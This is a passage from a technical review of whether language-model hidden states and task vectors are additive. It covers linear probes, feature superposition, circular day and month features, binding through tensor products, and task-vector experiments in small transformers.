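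The proofs also apply only to the last layer, where the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with a vector for each possible next token. Task vectors, however, come from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure there, and that nobody has explained why.

### Three versions with different formulas

The first version concerns what a hidden state consists of:

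h = h₀ + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h₀ is a constant vector, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the coefficient zᵢ says how strongly that feature is present. In the second version, a linear probe with weights wᵢ can read the feature:

wᵢ · h ≈ zᵢ

The third version is about control. Adding αaᵢ to the hidden state, for some number α, should change feature i in the model's output and nothing else. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the second half of this condition, which comes from Park and colleagues, as

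P(y | h + αaᵢ) = P(y | h)

where y is any feature that can vary independently of feature i. Injecting a task vector relies on this third version. Adding the vector for colour should make the model judge colour without disturbing its judgement of size.

### Why a sum may be unreadable

It is tempting to assume that if a state is a weighted sum of feature directions, a linear probe can read each feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this does not follow. They define linear representation by the sum

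f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

where f(x) is the model's vector for the text x. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector wᵢ whose reading is off by less than a tolerance ε:

|wᵢ · f(x) − zᵢ(x)| < ε

A linear probe can fail to detect a feature even when linear representation holds perfectly. Suppose a two-dimensional space represents red as (1, 0), blue as (0, 1) and green as (½, ½), and every object has exactly one colour. A simple rule can tell the three vectors apart, but green lies halfway between red and blue, so a linear probe's output for green is always the average of its outputs for the other two. A probe for green should output 1 for green and 0 for red and blue, but if it outputs 0 for red and blue, it also outputs 0 for green. No choice of weights gets all three errors below ½, and no threshold on the output separates green from the other two.

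Garg and colleagues trace such failures to interference. When a probe for feature i reads a sum, feature j contributes zⱼ(wᵢ · aⱼ) to the result, so the reading is accurate only if wᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features that are present. The feature directions do not need to be perpendicular to each other. If colour has the direction (1, 0) and size has (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) for colour and (0, 1) for size read both features without error.

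In this example, the colour probe would be a poor vector to inject. Adding (1, −1) to a hidden state raises the colour reading by 2 but also lowers the size reading by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) raises the colour reading by 1 and leaves the size reading unchanged. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's direction and its probe can be almost perpendicular. For the same number of features, linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation.

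The definition of linear representation also rules nothing out until someone specifies the features, because any vector is a weighted sum if each of its entries counts as a feature. In Olah's code with one neuron for every combination of colour and shape, the state is a sum of combination features but not a sum of a colour feature and a shape feature.

### A hypothesis about one model, layer, feature and dataset

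Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A single counterexample refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, which is that all features are directions. Most research relies on the weak form, which is that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute this form, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of them.

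The linear representation hypothesis can be stated for one model, one location in the model, one feature and one dataset. The feature is then linearly represented if some linear probe predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. That the model uses this representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can depend on how it is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time when pieces were labeled black or white, but 99% of the time when pieces were labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers who tried only the first definition might have concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly.

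By this standard, Shi and colleagues report several separate findings. Addition succeeds in IDEFICS-8B on CLEVR and fails in Qwen2-VL. These results are compatible, but they are too narrow to support a claim about complex tasks that names no model or dataset.

### Which representations count as the same?

Two copies of a model could produce the same outputs while storing their hidden states in different coordinates, and a claim about the model should then hold for both. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers rarely say which changes of coordinates they consider harmless, and that different choices lead to different hypotheses. A group action is the mathematical term for a consistent set of such changes.

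Suppose every hidden state h becomes Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. A difference v between two states becomes Av, because t cancels out. A probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. If A doubles the first coordinate, the difference (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), while the probe (1, 0) becomes (½, 0). Differences and probe weights are therefore different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and researchers often compare or swap them. Adding a probe's weights to a hidden state assumes a particular way of measuring lengths and angles.

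The remainder r for colour and size is built from differences between states, so changing coordinates turns it into Ar. If r is zero in one set of coordinates, it is zero in all of them. Changing coordinates can still change cosine similarities and how large r is relative to the effects of colour and size. Standardisation, which rescales each dimension separately, can therefore raise or lower a similarity without affecting whether additivity holds exactly.

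Whether the state for a complex task matches the sum of its two single-task states depends on where the zero point lies. If every state shifts by t, the complex-task state moves by t but the sum moves by 2t. Subtracting the baseline once from the sum, as Xu did for personas and tasks, removes this dependence.

The structure of a transformer allows some changes of coordinates that don't affect its output. For example, the query vectors in an attention head can be stretched if the key vectors are shrunk to match, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles among keys are not properties of the function that the model computes. This particular change doesn't alter hidden states, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

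One objection is that training produces a single set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model regardless of what other coordinates were possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry recurs across training runs.

### Why models might have linear structure

One reason is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a non-linear function, so it can respond to a linearly readable feature in a single step. Training may also favour linearity. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training a model to predict the next token with the usual objective promotes linear structure. Lee and colleagues point out that this argument covers only the last layer.

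The training data matter too. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could turn a subject's hidden state into that of a related object for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital. It failed for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. If tasks behave the same way, common subtasks might have cleaner vectors than rare ones.

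Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, offer the argument closest to the additive claim. They ask what an image model's vectors must look like if linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts are to work on all of them. For two colours and two sizes, there are four combinations, and a researcher might train the probes on three. They set three conditions:

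- Divisibility: for every combination, some vector exists that the probes would classify as that combination.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to the same image.

If all three conditions hold, each vector is exactly the sum of one component per concept, and changing different concepts moves the vector in perpendicular directions. The proof covers concepts with two values, linear probes trained by gradient descent on a standard loss, and two kinds of training set. The first contains just over half of all combinations of concept values. The second contains one starting combination and those that differ from it in a single concept.

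The derivation starts from a known result. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and only the training examples closest to that boundary determine where it lies. If some examples were further away than others, leaving out a close one could move the boundary and change the probabilities, which stability forbids. All examples must therefore be equally close. A colour probe then gives a large red object and a small red one the same score, so changing the size has no effect on the colour score. It follows that changing the colour shifts the vector by the same amount for either size:

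h(large red) = h(small red) + h(large blue) − h(small blue)

This is equivalent to the remainder being zero. The colour shift also points in the same direction as the colour probe's weights. Since changing the size does not affect the colour score, the size shift must be perpendicular to the colour shift. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that vectors with this structure allow the probes to generalise in the same setting.

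Stability is the most demanding condition because it requires identical probabilities, not just the same answers. The authors call it an idealisation. Without it, the probes could classify every combination correctly even if the vectors were not sums, so a model can generalise well in the ordinary sense without being additive.

### How additive are real image models?

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing models match this structure. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The images came from three datasets that systematically combine attributes such as shape, size, colour and position.

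To estimate the component for a concept value, such as "red", they averaged the vectors of all images with that value, after subtracting the overall average. They then computed

R² = 1 − (squared distance between vectors and their additive predictions) / (squared distance between vectors and their average)

with both distances summed over all images. A perfect sum gives 1. They kept only the part of each vector that the probes can read, and rescaled it to prevent a few dominant directions from inflating the score.

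The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and every model beat the baseline on every dataset. Uselis and colleagues describe this as partial factorisation. At a score of 0.5, the sum explains about as much as it leaves out. The full vectors may be even less additive, because the scores were computed after discarding everything that the probes cannot detect.

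Changes in different concepts were close to perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Changes within one concept had similarities of about 0.53 to 0.55. Because the researchers subtracted the average and compared changes rather than whole vectors, shared content cannot explain these similarities.

Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The probes were more accurate for models with higher R² scores. This correlation fits the theory, but better models could score higher on both measures for other reasons. A stronger test would be to make one model's vectors more or less additive and check whether accuracy on unseen combinations changes.

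### Days of the week form a circle

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. Monday follows Sunday, but a line from Monday to Sunday puts them at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another.

A two-dimensional representation can be a single feature, such as a circle, or two separate features, such as latitude and longitude. To distinguish these cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They looked for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from data. In GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years were among the highest-scoring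 of 1,000 groups.

To find out whether models use these circles, they gave prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers trained a probe that maps the hidden state of the day to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

where n is the number of the day. They then moved the state to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with the one for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a model can have a neat representation without being able to use it for this task.

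These results refute the claim that every feature is a single direction. They do not refute the claim that a hidden state is a sum, as Engels and colleagues say themselves. They replace each direction in the sum with a small set of directions:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates on the circle, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ are the directions that span its plane. The sum of a day component and, say, a language component would still be additive.

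Some relations do not correspond to one fixed vector the way the relation between "king" and "queen" does. If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, the steps from Monday to Wednesday and from Thursday to Saturday both mean "two days later", but they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. Moving forward two days is a rotation, which no single added vector can reproduce for every day. A task like this might have a task vector, but that vector cannot work by simply shifting the day along the circle.

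Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Lee and colleagues list further exceptions, such as spirals for numbers in some language models. They also mention a recurrent network that stores token positions in a concentric pattern, which contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis but is weak evidence about transformers.

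### Directions that change with context

The hypothesis is useful for adding vectors only if a direction means the same thing in different prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. The probe worked on new questions, but when the prompt said it was "opposite day" and included a few reversed answers, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

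The probe may have detected which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. The ratings for questions about basic science held, while those for questions about the model's own experience reversed. The reversal also occurred when another model had written the conversation, but putting a science fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect.

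These results refute the assumption that a probe's label remains accurate in every context, but they do not refute the weighted-sum version of the hypothesis. The probe still sorted the science questions correctly, so the direction had probably not moved much. The coefficients of certain statements had changed, as they would if the direction tracked what counts as true in the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that adding the same vector at different points in a conversation can have dramatically different effects. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. For a small added vector v, they approximate the change in the total probability of the words that express a concept by a product:

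change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(q) × corr(q, Jv)

Here Jv is the change in the logits that v causes through the later layers, and q is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor measures how strongly v affects the output. The second measures how uncertain it is, given the context, whether the next word will express the concept. The third shows whether v shifts the output towards the concept's words or away from them.

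In tests with 50 concepts and four language models, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low second factor reduced it by 95%. When the third factor was low, the vector could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied considerably between contexts.

These findings are evidence against the control version of the hypothesis, at least if it requires one vector to work everywhere. They do not rule out a fixed direction for the concept in the hidden state, because the later layers are non-linear and can respond differently to the same change. For this reason, a composed vector might fail in Shi and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2-VL even if the complex state were a sum.

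*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that the vectors for concepts depend on context, while the relations among them stay consistent. This may be a more serious difficulty, because addition could then work for vectors from the same context but fail for vectors from different ones. Composing task vectors always combines contexts, since each vector comes from a different kind of prompt. Directions also change from layer to layer, the subject of *Representations in Motion* (2026), so a vector from one layer may not have the same meaning at another.

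### From concepts to tasks

Even if every hidden state were a perfect weighted sum of features, complex tasks would not have to be sums of their subtasks. Substituting the weighted sum into the formula for the remainder gives

r = Σ [zᵢ(colour and size) − zᵢ(colour) − zᵢ(size) + zᵢ(neither)] aᵢ

where zᵢ(colour) is the strength of feature i in the prompt that asks only about colour, and so on. The remainder is zero if the bracket is zero for every feature. The inference therefore needs an extra premise with two parts: the model encodes a task as it encodes a concept, with its own direction, and it encodes each task independently of the others. Asking about size must not change how strongly the state encodes the colour task, and asking about both must not activate anything new.

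Task vectors are the best evidence for the first part, since Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues found single vectors that make a model do a task. The formal theory offers less support. Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of output words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept such as truthfulness has no such pair. The task of judging colour has no such pair either, because its answers, "yes" and "no", are the same as those for judging size. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but these concepts are still properties of the output rather than instructions.

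Independence is harder to justify. Uselis and colleagues derive it for properties of an image, such as being red, and only for models whose vector for an image does not depend on a prompt. A model that has learned to judge any pair of attributes might need similar structure for its tasks, but their proof does not cover this case. Xu also found a sizeable interaction between persona and task, which suggests that independence is at best approximate.

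A complex task can also require a feature that neither subtask has. A correct answer to "large red" depends on both conditions holding. If the model has a feature for this requirement that is active only in the complex prompt, the feature's bracket is 1, and its whole direction ends up in the remainder.

The answer itself causes a similar problem. Suppose one feature has strength 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". For a large red object, all three questions have the answer "yes", so the first three terms of the bracket give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the baseline prompt would have to contribute 1 for the bracket to be zero. For a small blue object they give 0, so the baseline would have to contribute 0. The bracket is zero for all four kinds of object only if the baseline question is whether the object is large or red, but by definition the baseline concerns neither property.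 Once the model has computed its answer, its state at the last token therefore cannot be an exact sum for every picture, unless other features cancel the difference. Additivity is more plausible in earlier layers, where the state may encode the task but not yet the answer.

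## What a sum of vectors can hold: theory and small trained models

If a hidden state is a sum of subtask components, later layers have to recover the components from it. A vector can be split in two in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 4) is both (1, 1) + (2, 3) and (3, 0) + (0, 4). The split is unique if the two parts lie along fixed directions that are not parallel, such as one for colour and another for size. Recovery is harder in a hidden state because it contains many components, and a model may use more directions than its space has dimensions.

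### How much the parts of a sum disturb each other

Suppose a hidden state h is the sum of k vectors of length 1, one for each feature that is active in the text. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with that feature's own direction aᵢ:

aᵢ · h = 1 + Σ aᵢ · aⱼ

where the sum runs over the other k − 1 active features. The correct reading is 1, and the rest is interference.

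For random directions, the typical size of this error is easy to derive. Rotate the space so that aᵢ lies along the first axis, which leaves all dot products unchanged. Then aᵢ · aⱼ is just the first entry of aⱼ. The d squared entries of aⱼ add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so the first squared entry averages 1/d. The entry itself averages zero because it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its variance is 1/d. The k − 1 dot products are independent, so their variances add up, and the typical error is

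error ≈ √((k − 1)/d)

With d = 4096, a common size for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the error is 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for two active features and 7/64 ≈ 0.11 for fifty. A component of strength 1 would still be detectable in either case, so a vector of this size can easily hold two subtasks.

The main obstacle is still keeping the components independent. If asking about size halves the strength of the colour component, the colour reading drops to about ½, no matter how many dimensions there are.

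The remainder r can be large even when the reading is accurate. If r had a random direction and length 1, the same length as the colour component, it would typically change the colour reading by only 0.016.

Real subtask directions may not be close to perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each adds 0.9 to the other's reading. A probe perpendicular to the other direction avoids this, but it must be 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as long, so it magnifies noise by up to that factor. If every direction and probe has a length of about 1, accurate readings require nearly perpendicular directions. But Garg and colleagues prove that if the vectors are long enough, linear probes can read many features accurately even when all the feature directions are almost the same. The sums of Shi and colleagues' task vectors may therefore still be readable, even though the vectors are highly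 similar.

### Storing more features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a trained network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called feature superposition.

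They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, W is a matrix that maps them to fewer dimensions, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a certain probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

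In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features in five dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A network without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the features were.

Opposite pairs show why both rarity and the ReLU matter. A single number can store two features as h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, as long as only one of them is active. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the results are correctly 0.8 and 0. With both at 0.8, h is zero and the network loses both features. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, both are active only 0.25% of the time.

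Feature superposition saves space by letting features that rarely occur together interfere with each other, so it would be a poor way to store two subtasks that a complex task needs at once. Training that often combined questions about colour and size would favour keeping their directions apart. If training never combined two subtasks, it would do nothing to prevent their components from partly cancelling out. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

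### How many features can a model read?

Garg and colleagues prove that a model with about k² log m dimensions has enough for linear probes to read each of m features to within a tolerance ε, whichever k of them are active. They also prove that the minimum number of dimensions is smaller than this by at most a factor of roughly log k.

The proof that this many dimensions are enough uses feature directions whose dot products with each other are all smaller than ε/k. Even if the errors from all k active features add up in the same direction, the total error in a reading is less than k × ε/k = ε. Random directions meet this condition when the dimension d is around k² log m / ε².

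The proof that a model needs nearly this many is less direct. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains two that interfere with each other. A counting argument then shows that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. When they are all active, the error exceeds ε.

Such bad combinations may be rare. In a typical combination, some features raise the reading and others lower it, so the total interference grows with √k rather than k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that without noise, linear probes read all m features to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

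d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For example, with 100,000 features, 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this formula allows up to 30 active features. The construction of Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every combination, allows only four. The proofs guarantee these numbers, but the true limits may be higher.

The more generous guarantee requires feature directions that are random and independent of each other. It also requires that the set of active features be fixed in advance and that their strengths not depend on the directions or exceed 1. The 1% chance of failure applies to one given combination of features, so a model could still fail on some others. In a trained model, the directions are not random, and the training data determine which features occur together. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

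Later layers may not be limited to linear reading. Results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every combination exactly. One method is to choose the combination with the smallest total strength among all those that would produce the observed vector. Garg and colleagues show that a probe followed by an offset and a ReLU does not achieve this recovery. Several layers together might, for instance by reading the strongest feature, subtracting it and reading again. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative procedures of this general kind, so a model might be able to use a sum that no linear probe can read.

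### Which attribute belongs to which object?

However many dimensions a model has, a plain sum loses some information. A picture with a red cube and a blue sphere has the attributes

red + cube + blue + sphere

and so does a picture with a blue cube and a red sphere. If the model simply adds up the attributes, both pictures give exactly the same vector. Addition ignores how the terms are grouped, just as it ignores the order of steps in a task. Recording which attributes belong together is known as binding.

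Binding matters for the running example of colour and size. Suppose a picture contains a small red ball and a large blue cube. The answers to "red →" and "large →" are both "yes", but the answer to "large red →" is "no". A model whose hidden state held only the sum of the picture's attributes could not answer "large red →" reliably, because a picture with a large red ball and a small blue cube would produce the same state.

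This rules out simply combining the two separate answers, but the hidden state could still contain a sum of instructions, "judge colour" plus "judge size", while the model examines the objects one at a time using the separate hidden states of different parts of the picture. Pictures like this one would be a good test of a composed vector, because a model that judged colour and size separately over the whole picture would get them wrong.

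One solution is the code that Olah discusses, which has a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. It can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle and a blue square. With this code, a neuron in the next layer could also respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. However, the number of neurons grows with the number of combinations.

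The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general solution in 1990, the tensor product. To bind a colour to a shape, it multiplies every entry of the colour vector by every entry of the shape vector and arranges the results in a table. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), cube (1, 0) and sphere (0, 1). The two scenes are then different tables:

red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere = [1 0; 0 1]

blue ⊗ cube + red ⊗ sphere = [0 1; 1 0]

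where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying a table by the vector for "cube" gives the colour of the cube, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. If the shape vectors were not perpendicular, some of the sphere's colour would leak into the result, which is interference again.

This method stays linear in two ways: a scene is a sum of its bound pairs, and reading a colour requires only a weighted sum of the table's entries. However, a bound pair is not the sum of a colour component and a shape component. With a blue sphere as the baseline, the remainder for a red cube is

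r = (red − blue) ⊗ (cube − sphere) = [1 −1; −1 1]

which has length 2, while the separate effects of colour and shape each have length √2 ≈ 1.41. A model that represented objects in this way would therefore clearly fail the additive test, even though linear probes could read its states perfectly.

Tensor products also take up a lot of space. Binding two 64-entry vectors produces 4,096 numbers, and binding a third produces 262,144. Later schemes known as vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by multiplying only corresponding entries. If every entry is 1 or −1, multiplying the bound pair of "cube" and a colour by "cube" again leaves the colour, because each entry of "cube" squared is 1. The other bound pairs in the sum become close to random noise.

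Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, used this scheme to examine language models. They gave the models analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" and trained a separate network to convert the hidden states into the code

(Denmark ⊙ krone) + (Mexico ⊙ peso)

where ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. They used 2,996 concepts, each represented by a random vector of 4,096 entries, and tested the network on analogies worded differently from those in its training data. They report that it extracts meaningful concepts from a range of models.

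This does not show that the models themselves bind concepts by multiplication. The researchers chose the target code, so the added network may do the multiplying. That network could also learn that the krone belongs to Denmark without finding any binding in the hidden state. A mismatched prompt such as "Denmark:peso = Mexico:krone" would help distinguish these possibilities. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their main method converts states in only one direction, so it cannot test whether the code affects a model's output. They also ran some steering experiments with a two-way version.

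### A transformer that learns sums rather than products

Researchers can compare the two kinds of code directly by creating the training data themselves. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five random processes running in parallel. At each step, each process produced one of three or four symbols, and the researchers merged the five symbols into a single token. The 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens were labelled only with numbers, so the labels didn't show that the tokens had parts.

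To predict the next token, the model must track what the earlier tokens imply about the processes' hidden states. It could store one joint estimate for all five processes, which corresponds to a tensor product, or store five separate estimates in perpendicular subspaces and add them up.

If two hidden coins are independent and their chances of heads are 0.8 and 0.6, these two numbers determine the probabilities of all four outcomes: 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. But if each coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, the coins could be independent or could always match, and the two separate probabilities are the same in both cases. Storing the parts separately therefore loses information unless they are independent given the tokens seen so far.

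Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state, and normalising an estimate removes one dimension. A joint estimate of all five processes so varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate estimates together vary in only 5 × 2 = 10.

| | Separate estimates | Joint estimate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in total | 10 | 242 | – |
| Dimensions for 95% of the variance | 10 | 135 | 11 |

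The model in the table had hidden states with 120 entries, too few to hold a full joint estimate. Shai and colleagues found much the same pattern in models whose hidden states had 480 entries, which was enough to hold one.

They then varied one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, to find which dimensions each one used. The five separate counts added up to 14 dimensions, but all five processes together used 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had not overlapped, so the overlap was small.

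The sum was already present in the model's token embeddings, before any attention. The 432 embeddings varied in only about 12 dimensions, the number required to represent five separate alphabets of symbols: two for each of the three alphabets with three symbols, and three for each of the two alphabets with four. Each token's embedding was therefore roughly the sum of vectors for its five hidden symbols. This is good evidence that training can produce additive token embeddings without explicit information about the parts.

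In another experiment, the model again learned separate representations, even though the processes were related. Each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it in a chain, but their hidden states were still independent given the observed tokens.

Shai and colleagues broke this independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell whether a particular token is genuine, and this uncertainty links the estimates for all five processes. With 20% random tokens, the model stayed close to the separate representation, although it lost some information that would have improved its predictions. With more random tokens, the model first compressed its states to about ten dimensions and later expanded them.

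Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are biased towards splitting the world into parts. A simpler explanation is that training makes the largest improvements first, and that separate estimates provide most of the benefit. Recurrent networks showed similar but less consistent results, so the bias is not unique to transformers.

These experiments support additivity for independent parts, but those parts differ from subtasks. The five processes always run side by side, and each determines its own share of the next token. In "large red", by contrast, the two subtasks jointly determine a single answer, and the model carries them out only when the prompt requires them.

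### Features that often occur together

Real features are rarely independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used networks like those of Elhage and colleagues but replaced the artificial features with words from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list and then reconstruct it.

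Interference can help when words often occur together. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and if their directions are similar, the presence of "December" also strengthens the reading for "Christmas". The network can then use fewer dimensions than if it kept the two words apart. The ReLU still removes false readings for words that are absent.

Networks with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, such as sports or names. With 800 dimensions, the groups were less distinct, but they became distinct again when Prieto and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The weights can be smaller when features share directions. If each feature has its own full-length direction, the sum of the squared weights is about equal to the number of features. If the network keeps just the main patterns in the data, the sum is about equal to the number of dimensions,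 which is smaller.

The months formed a circle, as they do in language models. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle without using a network, by analysing how often the month words occur together in the text. Such a shape can therefore come directly from word statistics.

If subtasks behave like these words, two that often occur together should have similar directions. Adding their vectors would then count the shared part twice. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5, projecting the sum onto either direction would give 1.5 instead of 1. This interference would affect unusual combinations most, because it comes from familiar ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a model has to represent Christmas without the usual contribution from December.

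### Task vectors when the tasks are known

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on data from known tasks. In one experiment, each task was a loaded die, and the model had to work out which die had produced a sequence of rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. A third experiment used linear regression.

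They define a task vector as the average hidden state for a task, late in a long sequence, minus the average over all tasks. They then tested whether each hidden state is a sum:

h ≈ overall average + task vector + vector for the current token

This worked well in the middle layers in all three experiments. For models trained on three tasks, the table shows how much of the variation explained jointly by the task and the current token comes from their interaction.

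| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The contrast makes sense because the next roll of a die depends only on which die it is, while the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on both the task and the current symbol. The representation seems to stop being additive where the model combines the task and the current symbol to make its prediction, much as a state that already contains the answer to "large red" cannot be an exact sum.

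Early in a sequence, when the tokens so far do not identify the task, the model's hidden state is close to a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that track each task's probability given those tokens. Yan and colleagues tested whether the model uses these weights by replacing them with random ones. The model's predictions moved towards the mixture implied by the new weights. For Markov chains, the KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

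This is strong evidence that a transformer can use a linear combination of task vectors. But as with the mixed prompts of Xiong and colleagues, the combination represents uncertainty about which of two tasks applies, not a single task that requires both.

New tasks are harder to explain with composed vectors. Yan and colleagues trained models on many different tasks and found that the models could also handle tasks they had never seen, but represented them in directions nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the common training tasks. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated at least 84% of the benefit of context on common tasks and at most 13% on new ones. Removing a small set of the perpendicular directions eliminated 85 to almost 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones.

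Any sum of subtask vectors lies in the space they span. If a model's own vector for a new complex task lies outside that space, the sum cannot match it. The sum might still work when injected, since the later layers may respond to the subtask vectors as usual.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. They tested the models on 12 of the word tasks used by Todd and colleagues, such as finding antonyms, and on strange variants that changed the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. The variants are close to complex tasks because each adds a second operation to a familiar one. The hidden states for the variants were nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the original tasks. If a state were the sum of the familiar task's vector and an equally long, perpendicular vector for the extra operation, half of its squared length would lie along the familiar vector.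 The result therefore counts against a simple sum, although a model that failed to recognise the strange task could produce the same pattern. Yan and colleagues describe this evidence as observational because they did not intervene on the pretrained models.

Some tasks may have no fixed vector. In a fourth experiment, Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random symbols. Predicting the next bracket requires information about the earlier ones. At positions that required matching a distant bracket, the identity of the string and its last three brackets left almost all the variation in the hidden states unexplained. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84% unexplained, while the full history of brackets left about 3%. The model was tracking a state that kept changing, which an average over many prompts cannot capture.

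### From small models to large ones

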